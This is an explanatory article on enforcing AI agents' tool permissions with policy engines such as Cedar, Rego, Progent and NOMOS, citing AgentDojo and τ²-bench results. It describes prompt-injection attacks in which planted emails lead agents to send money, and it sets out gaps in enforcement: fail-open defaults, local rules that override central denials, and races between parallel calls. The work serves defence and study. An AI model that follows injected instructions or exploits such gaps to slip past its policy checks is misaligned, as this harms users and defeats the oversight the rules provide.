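# Policy-as-code for AI agents: capability caps, contextual constraints, purpose binding and revocation

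## What an agent's permissions are and who checks them

Policy-as-code for AI agents means writing the limits on an agent's actions as rules in a formal language, keeping those rules under version control, and enforcing them with software outside the model. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a request to run a function, such as sending an e-mail or querying a database, and consists of a tool name and arguments. The model only produces text. Software called the harness gives it the conversation and the results of earlier calls, extracts tool calls from its output and runs them, so the harness can block a call before it runs.

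Agents need such refusals partly because they make mistakes and partly because outsiders can turn them against their users. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the agent carries them out with the user's tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this weakness to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data.

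An office assistant might have four tools: `read_inbox`, `send_email`, `list_transactions` (which returns recent movements on the user's bank account) and `send_money`. It can also delegate bookkeeping to a second agent. When the user types "refund the person who sent me money last week", the assistant correctly looks up the transaction and calls `send_money`. On another day the user types "summarize my inbox", and the assistant calls `send_money` again because one of the emails contains a planted instruction to pay some account. This second payment is theft, but a fixed rule on `send_money` cannot block it without also blocking refunds.

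Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that whether deleting an e-mail is appropriate depends on its content, the goal and whether the address is for work or private use. Hand-written policies and requests for confirmation were good enough, they say, when programs had little freedom and worked in few contexts. One newer answer is a policy language such as that of *Sapien* (2026), whose rules check each tool call together with the calls before it.

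### Who checks a tool call

Access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource, divides the check between two components. A policy enforcement point intercepts each request and carries out the decision. A policy decision point evaluates the rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", which means a person must decide. When the office assistant produces a call to `send_money`, the enforcement point holds it and sends the decision point the tool name, the arguments and anything else the rules need, such as the user's identity or the day's running total. Depending on the decision, the enforcement point then runs the function, returns an error to the model or asks the user for confirmation. Because the two components are separate, one set of rules can govern many tools, and a reviewer can read the rules without reading the harness.

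Together the two components act as a reference monitor, a component that every access must pass through and that the controlled program can neither bypass nor alter. The requirement to check every access, every time, is called complete mediation. Suppose the harness checks `send_money` but also gives the agent a command line, from which a script can reach the bank's web service. Payments made by the script then go unchecked. Portland State University's course notes, *Access Control and Authorization*, warn that a system may also store a decision and keep using it after the underlying authority has changed. The notes also recommend denying by default. An action that someone forgets to include in a list of permitted actions is blocked, whereas a list of forbidden actions with the same omission would allow it.

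Under the principle of least privilege, every program should run with only the privileges its job requires. The assistant that summarizes an inbox needs only `read_inbox`, so it would have no payment tool with which to follow a planted payment instruction. Applying the principle is fairly simple if someone knows the job in advance.

Many deployed tools don't authenticate their callers, so they cannot apply any rule that depends on who is calling. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard through which agents reach tools on remote servers. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, about 41% of which exposed tools with no authentication. In the same measurement, all 119 tested servers that used OAuth, the usual web standard for granting an application limited access to an account, had at least one authentication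 flaw.

### Permission and authority

A permission is a right, granted by the rules, to perform a stated operation. Authority is everything a party can bring about with its permissions, including through other parties. Miller and Shapiro adapted this distinction from Bishop and Snyder in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) and explained it using a password file as an example. Alice may read the file and Bob may not. If Alice may also talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file but still no permission to do so.

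The office has the same structure. The bookkeeping agent has no `read_inbox` tool, but it has authority to read the mail if the assistant forwards messages on request. It also has authority over the bank account, without a `send_money` tool, if the assistant makes payments when the bookkeeper asks. An auditor who looked only at the two agents' tool lists would miss both kinds of authority.

How far authority reaches depends on how the other parties behave, which in general nobody can predict, but one can compute a bound. The method is to draw the parties and resources as points and the permissions as arrows between them, then check whether any chain of permitted interactions connects the bookkeeper to the bank account. If there is no chain, the bookkeeper cannot affect the account. If there is one, the bookkeeper might be able to, and knowing what the programs along the chain do can narrow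 the bound. For example, a mail program that forwards only invoices passes on less authority than one that forwards anything. If a language model is in the middle of the chain, most of this narrowing is unavailable, because there is no code one can inspect to determine what the model will forward. Miller's notions of permission and authority were informal at first; *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions of them and of several such bounds, using a small object-oriented calculus.

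"Least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, and Miller and Shapiro consider the difference enormous. They compare two Unix commands that copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program two file names. Because the names could refer to any file, the program must be able to open whatever the user can open, so even its least authority covers the user's whole file system. `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same effect, but the shell opens both files first and gives the program two open channels. The second program doesn't need all the user's authority, although it still runs with it on ordinary Unix.

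There are likewise two ways to record permissions. Write them as a table with a row for each party and a column for each resource:

| | Inbox | Bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | read, send | list transactions, pay |
| Bookkeeping agent | none | list transactions |

An access-control list stores a column with its resource, so that the bank account carries a list of who may do what to it. A capability system stores a row with its party. A capability, in this sense, is an unforgeable reference that both picks out a resource and authorizes its use. (The term has nothing to do with how capable a model is. A capability cap is something else again, a fixed upper limit on the tools, arguments, amounts, rates or duration open to an agent.)

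According to *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003), access-control lists and capability systems differ in how programs make requests and how permissions change. Many people have taken the two systems to be equivalent because both record the same table, which leaves out these differences. Under an access-control list, a program names the resource it wants, and the system looks up whether that program qualifies. The name carries no authority, so the program exercises authority that it never selected, which Miller and colleagues call ambient authority. They compare it to a door without a key that opens by itself when the right person walks up. A program that uses capabilities has to choose which capability to use, as a person chooses a key.

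### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case against ambient authority, which comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Users could run a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX. That directory also held the billing records, (SYSX)BILL. A user who had learned this file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler held the licence and let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

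Although nothing had malfunctioned, the compiler was a confused deputy. It held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Checking file names would not have solved the problem. The compiler could not reject files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not reject everything in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to files in that directory, and the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Checking only for BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the compiler's two authorities, but soon had applications that needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for when a program could open a file needed fourteen boolean operators.

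In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability to the statistics file and receives another from the user for the debugging output. A user without a capability to the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, so the attack cannot begin.

An agent that reads mail is also a deputy with two masters, because it holds the user's authority over the bank account while taking in text from anyone who can send it an e-mail. Capabilities help less here than they did with the compiler. The agent already has a legitimate capability to pay, so the attacker need only supply an account number, and the confusion arises inside the model when it picks the recipient. Miller and colleagues concede that even for ordinary programs, removing ambient authority only makes it possible to avoid confusion, and the program must still keep each authority tied to the purpose for which it received it. Nobody can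 guarantee that a language model will do so. One remedy is to narrow the capability to one recipient and one amount. This is the idea behind attenuated tokens, which are credentials that a holder can restrict further but never widen.

### Why agents strain these ideas

Classical access control assumes that trusted code determines in advance which requests a program will make. Anyone with the source code of Hardy's compiler could have listed when it would write a file. Wei and Xiong call an agent "a subject that writes its own program". It chooses its requests as it runs, revises its plan after each result, and reads untrusted text while choosing.

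Least privilege is harder to apply to agents because the privileges a job requires depend on the agent's plan. In Wei and Xiong's example, an agent could draft a report locally from approved records or send the same records to an outside analysis service to produce it. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan are still excessive, because the first plan needs no disclosure. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, so the initial grant has to leave room for discovery while limiting what may follow. They distinguish such a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority for a task, from an approval, in which a person explicitly confirms a sensitive operation or a wider grant.

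Complete mediation is harder to define for AI agents, because checking every call to `send_email` does little if the permission doesn't specify which mail may go to whom. Wei and Xiong describe how a restriction can be lost as it passes through several systems. A user asks for one summary to be sent to Alice, the instruction becomes a credential that permits sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Each step includes a check, but none enforces the user's instruction. Limiting each agent also doesn't limit the whole task, since two agents that are each permitted one purchase can make two. And a message may still be queued after the user has withdrawn approval for it.

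A reference monitor can be misled through the information it receives, and Wei and Xiong classify prompt injection as an attack on the integrity of those inputs. If a rule allows payments "for refunds" and the policy decision point gets the purpose from the agent, anyone who controls what the agent reads can influence the decision. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish information that may inform a decision from information that may authorize one. For example, a trusted directory can supply Alice's address, but a retrieved document that asks the agent to copy in Bob cannot authorize the extra disclosure.

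Researchers disagree about how much of this access control should handle. Wei and Xiong argue that agents should be controlled through authorization rather than model alignment, but they offer a formal model and have not measured it in operation. Debenedetti and colleagues expected in 2024 that stopping stronger attacks would probably require models much better at telling instructions from data. Each view seems right about a different kind of harm. A rule can block a payment to an unknown account even when the model has followed injected instructions, but no payment rule can prevent injected text from leading the assistant to write the user a misleading summary.

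### Two test beds

AgentDojo measures how agents behave under attack. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, and its first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. In the bank, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment (16 × 9 = 144 pairs for the bank), which yields 629 security cases; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now more than 900. The attacker's text is placed where outside text would normally appear, in e-mail bodies and files. Ordinary code then checks the final state of the environment to see, for instance, whether money has moved, because a language model acting as judge might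 be misled by the same injection as the agent.

The benchmark has three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate, usually just "attack success rate", is the share of security cases in which the attack achieves its goal.

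Attack success rate means little without task success beside it, because a harness that blocked every tool call would have an attack success rate of zero. In 2024, models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without any attack, attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and a separate attack detector reduced that to 8%. The models are long out of date, but it is still true, as the same paper warns, that a defence against one particular attack is easy to build and that a real test needs attackers who adapt to the defence. The newer AgentDyn benchmark, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses, has longer and more open-ended tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so a defence that ignores all outside text will lose points.

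τ²-bench has no attacker. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, put the agent to work in customer service for a retailer (115 tasks), an airline (50) and a telecom company (114), with a second language model playing the customer. The agent receives a written policy in its prompt. By the count in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), the retail policy runs to 1,158 words and the telecom policy to 3,715. An extract in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) gives the flavour: the retail agent must authenticate every customer, even one who has already supplied a user ID, and must list the details of any change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. A developer could leave such clauses to the model or move them into the harness, which makes the benchmark a natural trial for policy-as-code.

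According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), each task requires the agent either to refuse a request that breaks the policy or to make the correct change. Telecom tasks add dual control, meaning the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. Task success is the share of tasks that pass the benchmark's checks, which may cover the final database, the state of the customer's phone or what the agent told the customer. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that k separate attempts at one task all succeed (systems-analysis.ru, *τ-bench*). An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of about 43%.

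Scores have risen quickly. In 2025 GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 82% to 94% in nearly all its runs on a corrected version of the three domains, but only 28% to 61% on harder tasks generated for the paper, so the high scores may partly reflect how narrow the benchmark is. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, also lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since included corrections in *𝜏³-Bench*. Each airline task is worth two percentage points, so small gains on the uncorrected set deserve little weight.

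## Policy languages and how a decision is computed

The policy decision point is usually a policy engine, a program with its own language for rules. Many engines take a request in four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource it affects, and the context, a record of anything else that matters, such as the arguments of a tool call. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), works this way. Two Cedar policies for the office assistant's payments could read:

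```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"office-assistant",
  action == Action::"send_money",
  resource == Account::"office"
) when {
  context.amount <= 200 &&
  resource.payees.contains(context.recipient)
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_money",
  resource
) when { resource.frozen };
```

Each policy has an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope in parentheses, and optional conditions. The first policy lets the assistant pay up to $200 to anyone on the account's list of payees. The second stops all payments while the account is frozen. The amount and the recipient come from the model's tool call, but the office's software supplies `payees` and `frozen` from its records.

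Suppose the user asks for a refund, and the assistant calls `send_money` with the amount 80 and the recipient `acct-4471`. The engine receives this request along with the account's attributes. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps. The engine selects the policies whose scope could apply to this principal and resource, so that it doesn't have to evaluate thousands of unrelated ones, and works out whether each is true. The permit is true because 80 is at most 200 and the list contains `acct-4471`, and the forbid is false because nobody has frozen the account. Cedar returns "allow" if at least one permit is true and no forbid is, and "deny" otherwise, so the refund goes through.

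Now an injected e-mail leads the assistant to send $150 to `acct-9902`. The amount is within the limit, but the recipient is not on the list, so the permit is false and the engine denies the call. No rule mentions `acct-9902`. The engine denies by default, and the attacker's account needed a permit that nobody had written. (If the assistant also had a tool for adding payees, the e-mail could have told it to do that first.)

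The engine also returns the policies that determined its answer, which are the true permits for an allow and the true forbids for a deny. For the stolen payment that list is empty, because no permit or forbid applied. Cedar has no "ask", but a harness could refuse the request when a forbid applied and ask the user when the request was denied only for lack of a permit.

If someone had frozen the account, the $80 refund would have matched both policies, and the forbid would have overridden the permit. This matters most when a policy set has several authors. Adding a permit can only widen what the whole set allows and adding a forbid can only narrow it, regardless of evaluation order, so a security team can write a prohibition that no later permit undoes. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an emergency shutdown written as a single forbid with no conditions. The drawback is that every exception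 to a prohibition has to be written into that prohibition's `unless` clause.

Cedar's error handling is less cautious. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any policy whose evaluation fails. This is safe for a permit, since at worst the engine denies something it should have allowed, but it is unsafe for a forbid. If the office's software didn't supply `frozen`, the engine would ignore the second policy and the assistant could pay from a frozen account.

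### What a tool can prove about the rules

Cedar's validator catches most errors of this kind in advance. The developer writes a schema listing the types of principal and resource, their attributes and the actions that apply to them. The validator then checks every policy against every kind of request the schema permits. The guarantee holds only if the data supplied at run time match the schema.

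A second tool analyzes what the rules mean by translating policies into logical formulas for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values would make a formula true. To compare two versions of a policy set, the tool builds a formula that is true for exactly the requests on which their decisions differ. If the solver finds such a request, the policy author receives it as a counterexample. If none exists, the two versions give the same decision on every possible request. Cutler and colleagues measured an average time of 75.1 milliseconds for this analysis on three sample applications.

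AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a policy edit that most human reviewers would mistake for a restriction. A rule permits bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition to the `unless` clause so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so the rule permits more orders. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule excluded, now gets the discount. Cedar's analysis reports the new version as more permissive. It can also find a `permit` rule that no request could satisfy or that a `forbid` rule completely overrides.

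A solver cannot determine whether the rules are the ones the author wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" and implements it as `context.input.amount < 500`. This rule is consistent and satisfiable, but it wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500.

There is good evidence that Cedar's engine computes decisions correctly. Cutler and colleagues modelled Cedar in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved that a request is always denied if any forbid is true or no permit is true, and that preselecting policies never changes the decision. These proofs cover only the model, and the production engine is a separate program written in Rust. The team compares the two on randomly generated inputs, and this testing has uncovered nearly two dozen bugs.

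### Rego, Progent and AgentSpec

Cedar can support this analysis because it has no general loops and only rudimentary text matching. Rego, the language of the widely used engine Open Policy Agent, is less restricted. It derives from Datalog, a language for logical queries over data, and has no built-in "allow" or "deny". Policy authors define their own answers, so a Rego policy for the office could return "ask" for payments between $200 and $1,000. They can also define their own rules for settling conflicts, which later readers then have to work out.

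The equivalence of two Datalog programs is undecidable, which means no procedure can determine it in every case, and Cutler and colleagues conclude that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build. They are not neutral, since they designed the competing language, Cedar, and they call parts of their comparison subjective, but the undecidability is a mathematical fact. Cedar ran 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego in their speed tests. This matters less for agents, because Rego's median time in the file-sharing test was still under a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to write a tool call.

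Two research languages are instead designed for agents. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. The payment rule would allow `send_money` when the amount is at most 200 and the recipient is on a given list. As in Cedar, forbid rules take precedence and a call that matches no rule fails. Each rule can also have a fallback for blocked calls: end the run, ask the user, or return an error message that prompts the agent to try another way. The error message is the default, and it lets an agent that has followed an injected instruction recover and finish the user's task.

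*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines rules with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model re-examine its plan. The checks are ordinary Python functions, so they can compute anything, including whether a robot is about to pour water onto something that should stay dry. Because of this flexibility, there is no general way to prove what a rule set permits. AgentSpec has no default deny, so an action that triggers no rule goes ahead.

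| Language | What a condition can contain | If no rule applies | What a tool can establish before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Comparisons, sets, group membership | Deny | Whether two rule sets agree on every request |
| Rego | Nearly any query over structured data | The author decides | Some type errors |
| Progent | Comparisons and text patterns on one call's arguments | Block | Whether a new policy allows any call the old one blocked |
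| AgentSpec | Any Python function | The action runs | Nothing comparable |

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written AgentSpec rules on agents that write code, control a household robot or drive. They gave the code agent risky instructions in 25 categories. It wrote 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the other 89, 58 did not contain the relevant flaw. The rules stopped the robot from completing any hazardous tasks, which it had completed up to 79% of the time without them, but also lowered its success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. Because the team consulted the dataset's risk descriptions when writing the code rules, the code results show that the language can express such rules but provide little evidence of how well a rule set would handle a risk its author had not anticipated.

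*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 systems that let users set permissions for agents. Only AgentSpec allowed fully arbitrary rules. None of the systems' developers had proved their enforcement code correct, so even a perfectly analysed policy depends on unverified code.

### Progent's changing policies and its results

Progent's main addition to the older languages is a controlled way to change the rules during a task. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have touched. After a tool call, the model may propose a replacement. Write A(P) for the set of calls that a policy P allows. An SMT solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), that is, whether everything the new policy P′ allows was already allowed under P. If so, the change takes effect at once. If not, it needs approval. Between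 approvals the permitted calls can therefore only shrink:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

A banking agent whose task is to pay Apple might start with permission to pay any recipient. Once a trusted lookup returns Apple's account number, the policy narrows to that number, and an instruction injected later cannot redirect the payment. Shi and colleagues call this kind of narrowing monotonic confinement.

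The Progent paper reports tests on AgentDojo in which GPT-4o was both the agent and the author of the policies. Without a defense, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. A model-written policy that stayed fixed for the whole task cut this to 2.5%, and updating the policy during the task cut it to 1.0%, with little change in the share of user tasks solved. In the 1.0% run, however, the system automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the low figure reflects how well GPT-4o wrote rules, not monotonic confinement. Denying every expansion was slightly more secure.

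No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but this is a best case because the experimenters assumed the reviewer would always restrict the recipient of `send_money` and reject any malicious address. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload would be light. Fully hand-written rules were tested on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time without a defence, 3.9% with model-written policies and never with hand-written ones. Most of the model's failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate tools. A human author avoided these failures by knowing which tools to trust.

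Shi and colleagues left out two of AgentDojo's attacks, which steer the agent towards one legitimate hotel over another. No rule on tool calls could stop these, because the attacker's preferred booking is as permissible as the user's. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent does not defend against attacks on what the agent writes to the user, and that its guarantees are only as good as its policies. The same paper warns that adversarial text in a tool result may lead the model that updates the policies to relax them. The solver can detect such a change, but only an approver can block it.

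Progent can also combine policies from several parties. A generic policy, such as an organization's, is applied first, and the task's own policy decides only the calls that the generic one doesn't cover. A task policy therefore can't allow a call that the organization forbids, but it can allow a tool for which the generic policy has no rule. Shi and colleagues' claim that the combination allows nothing beyond what the generic policy allows therefore doesn't follow from their algorithm. The task policy also can't block a tool that the generic policy allows. In the AgentDojo runs, the generic policy always allowed non-sensitive read-only tools, so no task policy could have stopped the agent from using them.

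### Policy engines in commercial agent platforms

AWS applies Cedar to agents in AgentCore Policy, which became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The engine evaluates every tool call that passes through a gateway between the agent and its tools. Earlier, when the agent asks which tools exist, the engine evaluates the policies with the arguments unspecified and leaves out any tool that would be denied whatever the arguments, so the model never reads that tool's description.

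Administrators can write the rules in Cedar or have a model draft them from plain English. When someone attaches policies to a gateway, AWS runs the analysis over the whole set and rejects the set if it finds, for example, a permit that a forbid cancels. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a trial mode in which the engine evaluates a new rule on live traffic without enforcing it and counts the decisions the rule would have changed. The trial covers only the requests that arrive while it runs. Administrators can also put the whole engine in this mode, and it then blocks nothing, even if every policy in it is marked as active.

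In Microsoft's view, general-purpose engines such as Cedar and Open Policy Agent lack a model of the agent's loop, so they don't specify when to consult the engine or what to send it. Its Agent Control Specification specifies both and leaves the rules to a language such as Rego. It defines eight checkpoints: when the agent starts and stops, when user input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and before the final output. At each one, the harness sends a standard record with the item under review, the session so far, and the findings of any classifiers. The check returns allow, warn, deny or escalate. A check after a tool call could remove an injected instruction before the model reads it, which a check on calls alone cannot do. The specification requires the system to fail closed, so an error counts as a denial.

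The same toolkit includes an older design, Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (draft, May 2026). Each rule has a numerical priority, and the matching rule with the highest priority decides. If no rule matches, the default action is "allow" unless the author has changed it. An empty list of allowed tools allows all tools. By contrast, an AgentCore engine with no policies denies everything, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*.

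The two companies also merge organization-wide and local rules differently. In AgentCore, all the policies on an engine count equally and any forbid wins, so local teams cannot override a central prohibition by adding policies. Agent OS reads policy files from a hierarchy of folders, with the organization's at the top. A local rule can replace a central rule of the same name unless the central rule is a denial, which the draft calls immutable. But this protects a denial only from local rules that share its name. A local "allow" with a new name and a higher priority still joins the merged list, and the engine reaches it before the denial. A local file can also declare `inherit: false` to drop the central rules. The draft offers a strategy in which any denial wins, but it is not the default. An organization that relied on central denials would also have to control who can edit the local files.

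Agent OS is also meant to fail closed, and it denies the request if evaluation crashes unexpectedly. When none of its own rules match, it can query outside engines such as Cedar. It skips any engine that reports an error, and if all of them do, it applies the default action, which is normally "allow". An outage that an outside engine reports as an error could therefore let a payment through, whereas a crash would have blocked it.

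### What a rule over one call cannot express

A payee list only partly distinguishes refunds from thefts. If the attacker's account is on the list because the office once bought something from the attacker, an $80 refund and an $80 theft to that account produce the same request, so they get the same decision.

A rule over one call also cannot limit a series of calls. Twenty payments of $200 to a known payee each satisfy the policy at the start of this section, but they total $4,000. The harness could keep a running total and pass it in the context, and the policy could then require `context.paid_today + context.amount <= 500`. This works as long as calls arrive one at a time. If the total is $300 and the agent issues two payments of $200 in parallel, the engine may evaluate both against the same $300 and allow both, bringing the total to $700.

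AWS has since added a second language, Dogwood, which accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds conditions on session history. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives examples such as requiring an approval before a transfer or keeping total spending under a budget. InfoQ (2026) reports that the engine has to store each session's events, and that a decision can take longer as the log grows. It also reports that a rule that is correct for calls in sequence can still fail when calls overlap. Cedar's formal analysis can't be used on policy sets with history conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

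## Turning written policies into enforceable rules

Most organizations write their policies in prose, which must be translated into rules before a policy engine can enforce them. Several systems now use a language model for the translation.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a standard document of this kind, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. An organization fills in one profile for each use of an agent. Its seven sections cover the agent's role, working environment and authority, the technical controls, test evidence, monitoring and sign-offs. The authority section sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For the office assistant, it might permit reading the inbox, allow payments to known payees once the user has confirmed them, and prohibit adding payees. The design is complete only when each of these limits has a technical enforcement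 point. The World Economic Forum wants the profile to become machine-readable policy-as-code as deployments grow, but for now the organization's engineers have to translate it into code.

A rule translated from a written policy can be malformed and block everything or nothing. It can also work but mean something different from the policy, or accurately reproduce a policy that was itself a mistake. Software can find most malformed rules, but only someone who knows what the organization wants can tell whether the policy was right.

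### How NOMOS compiles a policy

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a policy document into checks on tool calls. Each compiled rule contains a condition, the tools it applies to and the policy sentence it came from. A prohibition blocks a call while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition holds. If the relevant fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition lets it through, so the compiler defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

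The compiler makes four passes:

1. Parse splits the document into clauses and records where each one came from.
2. Extract is the only pass that uses a language model. For each clause, the model chooses the tools concerned and a condition from a fixed vocabulary that a person has prepared, such as "the user has not been authenticated". This pass runs five times, and a rule survives only if most of the runs produce it.
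3. Resolve compares each candidate rule with the available tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects it.
4. Materialize writes out the surviving rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

In an earlier version, the model wrote rules more freely and sometimes inverted them, blocking the permitted case. The model can now write only rules of the form "block when this condition holds", and fixed code determines whether the result is a prohibition or a precondition.

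Resolve relies on two tables that come with the vocabulary. For a condition p, Enable(p) lists the tools that can lift the block, and Reads(p) lists the arguments needed to evaluate p. Suppose a candidate rule guards the set of tools T. If p needs an enabling tool and the system has none, Resolve rejects the rule. If the rule demands the user's confirmation, Resolve removes from T any tool that only reads data. It then removes tools that take none of the arguments in Reads(p), and finally the enabling tools themselves:

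T ← T \ Enable(p)

If T is now empty, the rule has nothing left to guard, so Resolve rejects it. None of this needs a solver or a second model.

While the agent works, ordinary code evaluates the surviving rules in microseconds, using only facts from tool results and the user's messages. An injected e-mail may lead the agent to conclude that the user has approved a payment, but the code never uses the agent's conclusions as facts.

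### Rules that cannot work

The retail policy in τ²-bench tells the agent to begin by authenticating the user through an e-mail address or a name and zip code. From this, the model extracted a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. But the agent can authenticate someone only by calling `find_user_id_by_email` or `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, and the rule blocked both. A human employee would understand that these lookups had to be allowed, but software would have enforced the rule as written, so no user could have been authenticated and every tool would have stayed blocked. Both lookup tools are in Enable(p), so Resolve removes them from the rule and keeps the others blocked until the user is authenticated.

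Yu and colleagues counted the defects among all candidate rules from the five extraction runs, so the same mistake can appear more than once:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| The rule needs an argument that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
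| The rule covers "all tools" and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Defective candidates | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

After merging duplicates and discarding minority candidates, the compiler kept ten airline rules and five retail rules. In a separate test on a fixed set of candidates, the team switched off all the checks, and eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function. The problem persisted with a larger frontier model. Six of its 91 airline candidates relied on an argument that the tool lacked, and another would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the user was authenticated, although the airline has no authentication tool.

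Resolve examines rules one at a time, so it misses a deadlock between two rules that each block the tool the other needs. When a model drafts Cedar rules from plain English, AWS runs the draft through Cedar's validator and analysis tools and uses the errors to guide corrections. This would catch a missing argument but probably not the authentication deadlock, because the rule looks sensible for any single request and doesn't record which tools authenticate a user.

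### Violations and task success on τ²-bench

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled rules on a fairly small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B. To keep the evaluation independent of those rules, they checked the transcripts against separate rules they wrote by hand for each domain. With the compiled rules, the share of the airline agent's database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. In retail, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

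The airline agent also made far fewer changes (116 instead of 353) but solved more tasks. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be due to chance, but the rise from 23% to 37% in its probability of solving a task on all three attempts was statistically significant. An ineligible cancellation usually fails the task anyway, so blocking it gives the agent an opportunity to recover. Retail success hardly changed (52.4% to 50.2%). A stronger agent would presumably break fewer rules unaided and so have less to gain.

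Of the 40 retail violations that got past the compiled rules, 21 involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule, one on where refunds may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself. The hand-written checker also missed both clauses, so the violation rate appeared to be 3.3% instead of 6.9% until an audit found them. NOMOS allows any call that no rule blocks, so a clause the compiler misses goes unenforced without anyone noticing.

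### Rules that misstate the policy

A rule can pass every structural check and still mean the opposite of the policy clause it came from. The telecom policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that blocks payment requests when the bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rules over recorded runs in which the agent had worked without them. In runs where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

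This test can miss smaller errors. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a block on `update_reservation_flights`. That tool also changes the cabin, so the block prevents upgrades that the policy allows when basic economy passengers keep the same flights. The paper's hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

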